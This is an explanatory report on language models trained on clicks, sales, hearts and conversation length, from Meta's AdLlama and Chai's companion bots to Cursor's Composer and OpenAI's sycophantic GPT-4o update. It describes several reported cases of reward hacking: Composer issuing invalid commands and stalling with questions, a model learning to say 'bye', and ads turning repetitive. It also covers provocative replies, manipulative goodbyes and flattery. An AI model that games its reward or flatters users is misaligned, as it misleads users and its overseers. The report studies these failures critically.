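Models that write advertisements provide the best public evidence of what happens to a model when a company rewards it for commercial results. Advertisers want clicks and sales, so companies have openly trained these models on both and tested them on real customers.

### How Meta turned clicks into a reward

Advertisers on Facebook and Instagram set up their campaigns in Meta's Ads Manager. In November 2023 Meta added Text Generation, a feature that uses a language model to suggest rewrites of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can edit or ignore the suggestions and run up to five versions of the text, including the original. Meta's ad system then favours the versions that perform best.

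The first models behind this feature were versions of Llama 2 Chat, a small chat model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained to imitate examples of good rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor called AdLlama. The researchers, all current or former Meta employees, call their method reinforcement learning with performance feedback. It works like RLHF, but uses the behaviour of Facebook users instead of annotators' choices.

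1. Many advertisers had already tested several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same picture, title and audience. The researchers paired versions that differed only in the main text and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (CTR) as preferred. Each version had at least 2,000 showings. This gave them about 7 million pairs.
2. They trained a reward model on the pairs. They also tried training one to predict each text's CTR directly, but it was worse at ranking similar texts.
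3. They used about 5.5 million human-written texts for reinforcement learning, which adjusted the language model to maximise

expected reward − β × divergence from the reference model − α × length.

The first two terms are the usual RLHF objective. The third subtracts α for each token the model writes, because without this penalty the model tended to write ads that were too long.

When shown two texts it had not seen before, the reward model picked the one with the higher CTR only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the error probably came from noise in the click data. Suppose two texts have true CTRs of 3.1% and 3.3%, and each is shown 2,000 times. They would get 62 and 66 clicks on average, but chance can easily shift either count by eight. The better text would get more clicks only about 64% of the time, so even a model that always picked it would be no more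 accurate than that on such pairs.

The language model also learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. After a certain point in training, its scores kept rising while its ads became repetitive or irrelevant, as Goodhart's law predicts. The researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements to decide which saved version of the language model to keep.

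### The ten-week test

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to use either AdLlama or the latest imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations in total.

AdLlama raised CTR from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time (p = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the relative increase of about 1% to 13%. These figures adjust for differences between advertisers, such as their past CTR, budget and industry. The unadjusted rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a relative difference of 13%. The evidence that AdLlama increased clicks is fairly strong, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

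Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, an average of 19.9 instead of 16.8, although they did not create more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers preferred AdLlama's suggestions. The increase also makes the main result harder to interpret, because Meta's system favours the best of an advertiser's variations. Having more of them should therefore bring more clicks even if the average text is no more persuasive.

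The test may also have understated AdLlama's effect, because the researchers counted all the ads an advertiser created to prompt an immediate action, including those for which the advertiser ignored the suggestions. The effect on ads that used AdLlama's wording could be larger than 6.7%. The test compared AdLlama with an imitation model, so it measures what training on clicks added and does not show whether AdLlama writes better ads than people do.

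### Clicks, purchases and accuracy

Most advertisers care more about purchases than clicks. The researchers used CTR because purchases are so rare that conversion rates are much noisier. If one click in fifty led to a purchase, the two texts in the example above would produce little more than one purchase each. Meta would need to show them about fifty times as often to compare them as reliably by purchases as by clicks.

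An ad can attract more clicks without increasing sales, for example by hiding the price. The paper calls the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment. The test did not measure purchases, so this claim assumes that the additional visitors were about as likely to buy as the others.

The AdLlama experiment measured clicks, showings, and the numbers of ads and variations. It did not measure whether the ads were accurate or whether readers were glad they had clicked. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimise for creativity, for following an advertiser's instructions, or for variety across the platform, but they do not discuss truthfulness. Advertisers had to select each text before Meta could show it, which gave readers some protection. An advertiser would presumably reject text that promised a discount she wasn't offering, but one who was happy to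 exaggerate would have less reason to object to misleading text. AdLlama may have learned to write more clearly, to mislead people, or both, and its click-through rate cannot show which.

### Learning from live clicks

Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, trained a model to write product titles for ads on a large shopping platform (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*). They collected shoppers' reactions to the model's own writing, whereas AdLlama learned from ads that people had written.

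When the researchers simply prompted a language model to write titles, the CTR was 9.8% lower than for human-written ones. They then had a model write five titles for each of 200,000 products, imitating the style of successful ads, and tested these against the human-written titles for two weeks on 5% of the platform's traffic. Whenever a generated title won, they recorded the two titles as a pair, collecting 500,000 pairs. They trained the model on these pairs with a form of direct preference optimization, which does not need a separate reward model.

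Most products received too few views for a reliable comparison. An earlier model, trained on 50,000 pairs, had beaten the human-written title for only 42% of products. The team therefore ran a duplicate test at the same time and gave more weight to large wins and to wins that both tests confirmed. For example, two generated titles that beat the human one by 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points would have initial weights of 2.5 and 1.25. If the second title did not win in the duplicate test, its weight would halve to 0.625.

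In a new two-week test on a million other products, the final model's titles had a CTR 4.76% higher than the human-written ones. Training without the weights gave a 3.48% increase, and imitating only the best title for each product gave 0.92%. So most of the improvement came from learning how winning titles differed from losing ones. When Alibaba used the model for all its traffic, from late 2024, CTR was only 1.11% higher than with human-written titles, and revenue per thousand showings was 1.02% higher.

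Some of this improvement may have helped shoppers too. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the human-written titles are crammed with keywords, while the model's are shorter and easier to read. But the live tests measured clicks and revenue, so they don't show whether shoppers bought things that suited them better.

### Adding sales, accuracy and variety to the reward

Baidu, which runs a large Chinese search engine, went further by training a model on predicted sales. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes ads in response to searches. Its main reward is the predicted share of ad showings that lead to both a click and a conversion. This prediction comes from a separate model trained on clicks and conversions together, which helps because purchases are scarce.

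The system also has a quality reward and a diversity reward. The quality reward covers length, format and relevance, and penalises factual errors and exaggerated or misleading claims. The diversity reward penalises overused phrases, because a model will otherwise repeat a successful phrase until readers stop noticing it.

In a live test, RELATE's ads converted 9.19% more showings than an older model's ads. The imitation model that Baidu used just before RELATE had beaten the same older model by 5.25%. If the two figures are comparable, reinforcement learning added about 3.7%. The share of texts that passed Baidu's automated compliance check also rose, from 83% with the imitation model to 94% with RELATE. Training on sales does not have to make ads less compliant if compliance is also rewarded.

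The researchers also trained versions without some of those protective rewards. The table gives the results after 150 training steps. "Semantic quality" combines correctness, relevance and avoidance of risky claims.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversions per showing | Semantic quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 | 0.478 |
| The above plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 | 0.211 |
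| The above plus diversity | 0.320% | 0.621 | 0.894 |
| The above plus semantic quality | 0.184% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| All rewards, with some penalties tied to specific words (RELATE) | 0.203% | 0.939 | 0.965 |

Adding the conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions but cut semantic quality by a quarter. The complete system raised quality above its original level but kept less than a quarter of the gain in predicted conversions. These results are the clearest sign in the three studies that a commercial reward can conflict with accuracy and relevance. They do not show that the ads became less truthful, because the quality score combines several things.

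It is also unclear whether protecting quality reduced Baidu's sales. The high figure of 0.450% is the reward model's prediction, and a model trained to maximize its score may have found texts that the reward model overrated. Wang and colleagues give live results only for the complete system, so they report none that would test this prediction.

The RELATE examples are also relevant to chat because they start with people looking for information. The older models tended to give general information. RELATE still answered the query, but organised its answer to lead towards the advertiser's service. The researchers count this as a success. It is a success for an ad, but an assistant that did the same in an answer it presented as neutral would be giving worse advice.

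### Automating whole campaigns

Writing the text is only one part of running an ad campaign. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta wanted to let businesses create and target ads entirely with AI by the end of 2026. Much of the targeting was already automatic. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), an advertiser using Meta's Advantage+ system provides an objective, a budget, a country, and materials such as pictures and text. The system decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. If the advertiser specifies an audience, Advantage+ treats most of those choices as suggestions, but it applies limits on location and minimum age.

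Meta has since automated more of the creative work. In June 2026 it announced an "end-to-end" suite for which advertisers need to supply only context and guidance (Hale 2026, *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools*). The new features included tools for generating text and testing ads (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*). In October Meta presented AI agents that work inside Ads Manager (Engage 2026, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*) and a studio that can turn one video into several versions (MediaPost 2026, *Meta Unveils Enhanced AI Business Assistant, Automated Ad Tools*). Some of the tools were still in testing (Hutchinson 2026, *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026*). A business can now leave most of a campaign to Meta, but it still has to decide what to sell and how much to spend.

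Meta said in its *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that over 9 million small businesses were using at least one of its AI tools for creating ads. It put the annual run rate of its end-to-end Advantage+ products at over $75 billion. That is about 32% of Meta's annualized ad revenue, based on $59.4 billion for the quarter.

That run rate had already passed $60 billion nine months earlier, when it equaled about 30% of Meta's ad revenue, according to the company's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Automated campaigns have therefore grown only slightly faster than Meta's ad business as a whole. The run rate can also include income from ads written by people. Rijo explains that a campaign qualifies for Advantage+ if Meta controls its budget, audience and placement, so a person may have written all of the text.

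Meta can afford to continue this work. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September, up 26% from a year earlier. Ads brought in $63.1 billion of that, and the average price of an ad rose 14%, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta attributes part of its growth to AI, mostly to better systems for choosing ads and posts. It does not say how much comes from AI-written text, so AdLlama's 6.7% cannot be used to estimate that text's share of revenue.

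Google has offered a similar product, Performance Max, since 2021. The advertiser sets a goal and a budget and supplies text, pictures and videos. Google's system combines them into ads and selects where to show them across its search engine, YouTube, Gmail and other services. In 2025 Google added AI Max, a set of features for search campaigns that can generate new headlines to match a person's search.

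A system that tests several texts and shows the most successful one can make ads more persuasive without changing the model that wrote them. Products such as Performance Max and Advantage+ are therefore weak evidence that a company trains its writing models on clicks. AdLlama is much stronger evidence because Meta's researchers published the reward used to train it.

### From ad writers to assistants

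The three studies show that a language model can learn to write more effective ads from clicks and predicted sales, even when the signal is so noisy that a reward model barely beats guessing. The same methods would probably work on chat answers. But AdLlama, Alibaba's title writer and RELATE are separate models, each with one narrow job. Meta built AdLlama by training a copy of a chat model, which left the original unchanged, and none of the studies describes using the results in a general assistant.

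Jiang and colleagues suggest also using the method to train customer service agents, with rewards such as satisfaction scores or the share of problems solved. They also mention teaching materials and public health messages. Some of these measures are much closer to users' interests than clicks are. An agent that learns to solve more problems is an improvement, but training on satisfaction scores may only make it more charming. Later laboratory experiments test whether training for sales also makes models deceptive.

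Meta already combines conversation with selling in its Business Agents, which answer customers' questions and recommend products on WhatsApp and Messenger. In July 2026, more than a million businesses were using them each week. Movida, a Brazilian car rental company, uses its agent to handle bookings from the choice of car to the payment. Mark Zuckerberg said he expected more of these products to work like Meta's ads, with businesses paying only when Meta achieves results for them.

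Under that arrangement, Meta would earn more from an agent that closed more sales, and it would have a record of which conversations ended in a sale. Meta could turn those records into the same kind of training pairs that AdLlama learned from, with whole conversations in place of ad texts. Zuckerberg presented payment by results as a way to charge businesses and did not say that Meta would train the agents on the results.

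## Field experiments: chatbots trained on user reactions and conversation length

In 2023 Chai Research, which makes the companion app Chai, published an early large test of a chatbot tuned on whether people kept talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) ran the app's companion characters on GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. They had trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland.

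### How "the user kept talking" became a reward

1. The researchers labelled each chatbot reply in past conversations as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages. They began with one message and later found that two worked better. Suppose the chatbot sends six replies and the user leaves after the sixth. With the threshold at two, the first four replies count as engaging and the last two do not.
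2. A reward model learned to predict these labels from the latest part of the conversation. It was a version of GPT-2, an older and much smaller language model, and it trained on up to 24 million labelled replies.
3. Whenever a user wrote something, GPT-J drafted four replies, and the app showed the one with the highest score.

The labels cost almost nothing because they required no annotators. Chai Research wrote on its blog that the app served over 70 million replies a day and that users regenerated about 20% of them, or about 14 million signs of dissatisfaction a day.

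In A/B tests, adding a reward model trained on all 24 million replies made the chatbot's conversations about 50% longer. Each tenfold increase in the training data added about 11 percentage points to that gain. The paper's summary gives an increase of up to 70%, which is higher than any of its detailed results. The 70% figure may combine two of those results. One reward model lengthened conversations by 51%, and choosing among 16 drafts instead of four lengthened them by another 14%, for a combined increase of about 71%.

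### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai's goal was user retention on the thirtieth day. A retention test takes a month and exposes new users to a model that may be bad, so the company used conversation length as a quicker substitute.

Irvine and colleagues also trained the reward model to predict whether the user would regenerate a reply. With 12 million training examples, this lengthened conversations by only 21%, compared with 51% for predicting whether the user would continue. They were not surprised, since rewarding continuation is much closer to rewarding conversation length, which they were measuring. A user can be satisfied enough with a reply not to regenerate it and still end the conversation there.

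A separate test followed new users for 30 days and gave a different ranking. All figures are changes relative to having no reward model.

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

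Predicting regeneration barely lengthened conversations but improved retention about twice as much. The margins of error are around 4.5 points, so the true gap could be much smaller. If 10% of new users would otherwise have stayed for a month, the best result would raise that to about 13%. That result came from a chatbot whose conversations were 17% longer, so the paper's headline gains of 70% in conversation length and 30% in retention come from different systems.

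It is unclear why the regeneration label did so well. Users regenerated about as many replies as they did under the other reward models, so a drop in bad replies does not seem to explain it. Conversation length was a poor predictor of which users would come back, even for a company that wanted both long conversations and returning users.

Chai's main measure of conversation length also left out the longest conversations, so it could not show how the reward model affected the people in them. Half of the conversations in the app had ten messages or fewer, but a few were so long that they made the average unstable, so the researchers counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. Their records for 25 October 2022 contain 531,044 conversations. Based on the percentages they give, roughly 6,400 of these had more than 500 messages and about 530 had more than 5,000.

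### What kind of reply gets a reply

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) examined how chosen replies differed from rejected ones, which Chai did not do. The study used records from BlenderBot, a chatbot Meta had opened to the public. For each recorded conversation, the researchers generated 20 possible replies, and a classifier picked the one most likely to have a given effect on the user.

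When the classifier selected the reply most likely to get any answer, the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%, and the share of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. The chatbot also asked for information more often. Pang and colleagues suggest that it was provoking people into responding again. Human judges liked these replies no better than BlenderBot's usual ones. When the classifier instead selected replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words, controversial replies fell to 8.5% and unfriendly ones to 6%, and the judges preferred these replies.

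The percentages are consistent with a sample of 200 replies. If that was the sample size, the rise in controversial replies was 15 replies and could be due to chance. Another language model labelled the replies, though it agreed with the researchers over 90% of the time. The study offers some evidence about Chai, whose first reward was almost identical, but users talking to a fictional character such as a pirate may want provocative replies.

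### Three uses of engagement data

Chai's experiments did not change GPT-J itself. If the company had switched off the reward model, the chatbot would have immediately returned to its old behaviour. Companies can use engagement data in three ways, which differ in how much they change the model.

- **Choosing between finished models.** The company builds several versions, gives each to a random group of users and keeps the one with the best figures.
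- **Choosing between replies.** The model drafts several answers and a reward model picks one. This can only select from what the model would have written anyway.
- **Updating the model's weights.** The weights are the model's parameters. Changing them can make the model write things it almost never wrote before, and the change goes wherever the model goes, including into conversations unlike those it trained on.

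Chai later compared finished models too. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had three small models take turns at random within the same conversation. The mixture beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both retention and time spent. The researchers took this to mean that users found the mixture more "useful", although they measured only how often users visited and how long they stayed. Character.AI also used live experiments to choose between models. One of its data scientists calls them "the tiebreaker" on a customer page published by Statsig, the A/B testing company that OpenAI bought.

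### Meta's reward for hearts

Users of the Meta AI assistant can press on a reply and add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to get more of these "love" reactions. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like the assistant would probably both give more hearts and keep using it.

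Users gave a heart to only about one reply in a thousand. The researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a heart. They then trained the assistant on three rewards: helpfulness as judged by annotators, with a weight of 0.7; safety, with a weight of 0.3; and hearts, with a weight that varied between versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

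| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is well beyond what chance would explain, but it comes to only about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks. The gains were largest in role play, relationship support and companionship.

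The last column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one, and the model learned to say goodbye. In one conversation the user typed gibberish and the most heavily trained version repeatedly wished them a fantastic day. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Training on hearts taught the assistant to end conversations, whereas Chai's reward favoured replies that kept people talking. The effect depends on the particular signal, and the term "engagement" is too broad to predict it.

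Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher. Those percentages mean little, because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The usual formula for reward models implies that, with a gap of 0.25, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, a noticeable but not severe loss.

A more serious worry is that the researchers' heart predictor seemed poor at telling factual answers from false ones. They thought it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give refusals a heart. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

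The same predictor can help a company choose between finished models. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the predictor's average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues suggest using it to block any release that would earn fewer hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. A company that did this would be selecting for cheerfulness even if it never used hearts in training.

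### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of Meta's companion characters and tested eight on the public between August 2024 and April 2025. Seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, each relative to the model then in use. Some of the increase came from images. Letting users request images raised breadth by 1.7%, and a later version that also sent images unprompted and included other changes added 2.1%.

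The twelfth version failed in the live test, where breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. Before release, a reward model trained on users' conversations had scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, far more often than usual. A second reward model, trained on conversations with staff and contractors, had scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Training had fitted the new version to one reward model rather than to users' preferences, and it used emojis heavily. The team now treats disagreement between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep these win rates below 65%.

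Unlike the researchers who trained on hearts, this team decided against using user reactions directly as a reward for updating weights. It had several reasons:

- People often skip the thumbs-up when the character asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-ups prefers long answers to questions.
- They also tend to give it at the end of a chat, where flattery and pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.
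- Rates of approval differ between romantic role play and image requests, for instance, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

This is why the team used predicted reactions only to select training examples and based the reward on annotators' rankings. The rankings are a cleaner signal, but they still measure engagement. Likewise, the 65% limit protects Meta from a model that scores well but fails to engage people, without protecting users from one that engages them too well. The project had separate safeguards for users, including automatic safety filters and adversarial testing before release.

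Some of the changes were clearly good for users. Characters broke their instructions in 26.6% of test replies in the second version and 5.8% in the eighth, and they refused far fewer harmless requests. Changes in tone are harder to judge. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and fewer replies were preachy, which could mean that the characters became more polite or that they became less likely to tell people unwelcome things.

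The characters were also worse at technical work than the standard Llama model of the same size. The seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics and 66.6% on a programming test, while the standard model scored 68.0% and 86.0%. The seventh version came before the public launch, so reactions from the general public had little to do with these lower scores. They are therefore weak evidence for the trade-off that critics of engagement training fear. Nearly any narrow retraining can erode skills that it doesn't exercise, and companion chat requires little mathematics.

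### Other products that learn from their users

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the companion app Talkie, updates its role-play model using regenerated replies and the time people spend. It says in *A Deep Dive into the MiniMax-M2-her* that session length predicts satisfaction well, and better than the number of messages does. MiniMax discards signals that fail a quality check before training, and it has to stop training early, often by the second pass through the data, because the replies lose their variety. One of its automatic tests checks whether a character's reply contains a "hook" that invites an answer. In the Harvard audit, Talkie was among the apps that most often answered a goodbye manipulatively, but MiniMax does not report how this training changed users' behaviour, so nobody can trace those replies to the training.

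Other systems learn how to start a conversation. *InitGen* (2026) describes an assistant that suggests openers before the user types anything and learns from which ones people click. Adding the user's location and profile to its inputs raised the click-through rate by 11.6%, so a company can measure what it gains from knowing more about its users.

Rewarding a chatbot for return visits does not have to lengthen conversations. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a live test in which the share of users who came back within a week rose by 2.6 percentage points, while sessions became 19% shorter. Total time in conversation did not clearly change. Users also expressed more appreciation and positive feeling, and they agreed with the chatbot more often. They may have been getting better help in less time, but users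 would probably also agree more often with a chatbot that had learned to tell them what they already thought.

### Rewards for finished work

Coding assistants offer a useful contrast because programmers can delete changes they dislike. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) explains how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete tool on which suggestions people accepted. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) described a similar method for Composer, Cursor's model for editing whole projects. The company says it turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model's weights, checks the result against standard tests and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

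Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor initially discarded training examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A company that trained its chatbot to get more replies from users might never have noticed the problem, because needless questions would have increased the reward.

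*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) trained a customer-service agent by checking the individual claims in its answers against imperfect answers from human staff. In a live comparison with an older scripted bot, the agent handled 80.8% of conversations without a person, up from 63.3%, and used 48% fewer messages. Fewer customers had to make contact again within five days (39.8%, down from 42.7%). The new agent would score much worse than the old bot on almost any engagement metric. Customers' satisfaction ratings were also slightly lower, so a company that trained on ratings alone might have kept the old bot. Much of the improvement presumably came from replacing a script with a language model, regardless of the reward used to train it.

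### Wellbeing and accuracy

The studies that learned from users differ in how they used the data, but their live tests measured much the same things.

| Study | Signal from users | Use of the data | Main outcomes in live tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine and colleagues | Kept talking, did not regenerate | Choosing between replies | Conversation length, retention |
| Lu and colleagues | Came back, spent time | Choosing between finished models | Retention, time spent |
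| Pang and colleagues | Replied, wrote at length, sounded joyful | Choosing between replies | None (recorded conversations) |
| Han and colleagues | Hearts | Updating weights | Hearts |
| Nie and colleagues | Kept talking, thumbs-up, weekly activity | Updating weights, choosing between finished models | Engagement breadth and depth |
| MiniMax | Regenerated replies, time spent | Updating weights | None reported |
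| *InitGen* | Clicks on openers | Updating weights | Click-through rate |
| Jackson and colleagues (Composer) | Responses to code edits | Updating weights | Edits kept, dissatisfied messages |

None of these live tests measured whether people were less lonely, slept better or saw more of their friends. This hardly matters for a coding tool, but it is the most important omission for Chai and Meta's characters, because higher retention could mean either better company or a habit that is harder to break. In a separate Chai study of safety, *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) found that some moderation could raise retention, although heavy-handed moderation seemed to spoil the experience. That is encouraging about offensive language but is little evidence about dependence, since users can also spend too much time with a polite companion.

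The live tests did not check whether replies were true, either. Accuracy matters less for a chatbot playing a fictional pirate than for Meta AI, which people ask about medicines and tax. In Meta AI's case, the heart predictor could barely tell true answers from false ones. Users' reactions may contain too little information to improve answers to difficult questions. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) trained models on the feedback people give in passing, such as a request for clarification. This helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

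Chai and Meta could have learned, at little extra cost, whether their more engaging chatbots were also better. They had already assigned thousands of people at random to different chatbots, which is the expensive part of a good experiment. They needed only to add a short questionnaire for both groups at the end and a fact-check of a few hundred replies from each chatbot.

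## A case report: the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, the model most of them used by default. The company had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal much like the hearts that Meta used. Four days later, OpenAI started withdrawing it because it flattered people. This is the best-documented case of a popular general assistant getting worse after a company rewarded it for winning users' approval, though much of the documentation comes from OpenAI.

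### What changed in training

OpenAI published two accounts of the update within about a week. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second and more detailed, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

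OpenAI trains each update with several reward signals, which favor answers that are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's rules, and appeal to users. It tests many small changes separately and then combines them. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

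A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.10, and three changes reduce that advantage by 0.06, 0.03 and 0.03. Under the RLHF formula, with β at 0.01 and a reference model that is equally likely to give either answer, the largest change alone leaves the model flattering less than 2% of the time. With all three changes, the flattering answer's reward is 0.02 higher than the candid answer's, and the model flatters 88% of the time.

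The two accounts differ slightly on the ratings. OpenAI describes them in the first as an established part of how it teaches its models, but says in the second that the April update introduced an additional reward based on them. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but outsiders cannot tell how much the April reward differed from that earlier use.

### Tests, doubts and release

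The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because one of the measures was the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, which the training had just used as a reward signal. A model trained to get more approval will probably get it whether or not the model has improved.

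OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, and some of them felt that this one was slightly off. The company's published rules discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not test for it. OpenAI decided to release the model because its metrics were good, despite the unease of a few staff, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

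OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems, such as sycophancy and deception, block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to invite some users to try new versions early, and to publish the known limitations of small updates. These promises address what went wrong in April. Another promise, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, is harder to assess. If OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by whether people kept coming back, it could reward flattery again.

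### What staff told the New York Times

In its accounts of the update, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the results of its A/B tests but does not describe them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), provides more detail. The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Their main claims about the update come from different kinds of source.

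| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| From early 2023, OpenAI paid a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among staff | Nick Turley, head of ChatGPT, by name |
| By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week was an important yardstick | The reporters, with no source given |
| In A/B tests, users preferred the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily | Four unnamed employees |
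| The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off | One unnamed member of the team; OpenAI confirms that some testers felt this |
| The team opened a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |
| OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which was also sycophantic | The reporters; Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic |

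The employees' account differs from OpenAI's on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. If the Model Behavior team was discussing sycophancy in its own channel before the release, the warning was clearer than the company admitted. The two accounts are compatible if that discussion never became a formal finding, and OpenAI acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

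OpenAI kept GG because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions. HH was in full release for only a few days, so it cannot have caused most of the flattering conversations that later became notorious.

### Four explanations

Ordinary preference training, which can amplify people's taste for agreement, probably explains part of what happened. GG was already sycophantic before OpenAI added the April reward, which supports this explanation. As early as March, OpenAI's leaders were receiving emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way nobody ever had. But this general tendency does not explain why HH was so much worse that users complained at once.

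OpenAI's explanation, that it made an honest mistake in combining rewards, accounts for the sudden change but is less convincing about why the update was released. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had recently listed sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, yet OpenAI's release tests didn't cover it. That may have been an oversight, but companies also tend to measure what they care about most, and OpenAI had been measuring return visits for two years.

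Memory seems to have mattered less. OpenAI says it has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. When one user asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", which it could have said without any record of earlier conversations. OpenAI also didn't mention changing the memory feature when it restored the older model.

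The four employees' account suggests that a higher return rate counted in HH's favour, but it does not show that this was decisive, because users also preferred HH's answers. Any commercial pressure came from growth, subscriptions and the need to impress investors, not from advertising, which reached ChatGPT nine months later. The update's rapid withdrawal is evidence against the idea that OpenAI would accept any amount of flattery in exchange for usage, although public embarrassment can also drive users away.

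These explanations are compatible. Most likely, preference training had already made GPT-4o somewhat flattering, the combination of changes in April made it much more so, and OpenAI released the update despite some people's doubts partly because its approval and usage figures were good.

OpenAI could test much of this by retraining the update without the new ratings reward and measuring how much flattery remained, then repeating the measurement with memory switched off. If the retrained model still flattered more than its predecessor, the reward was not the main cause.

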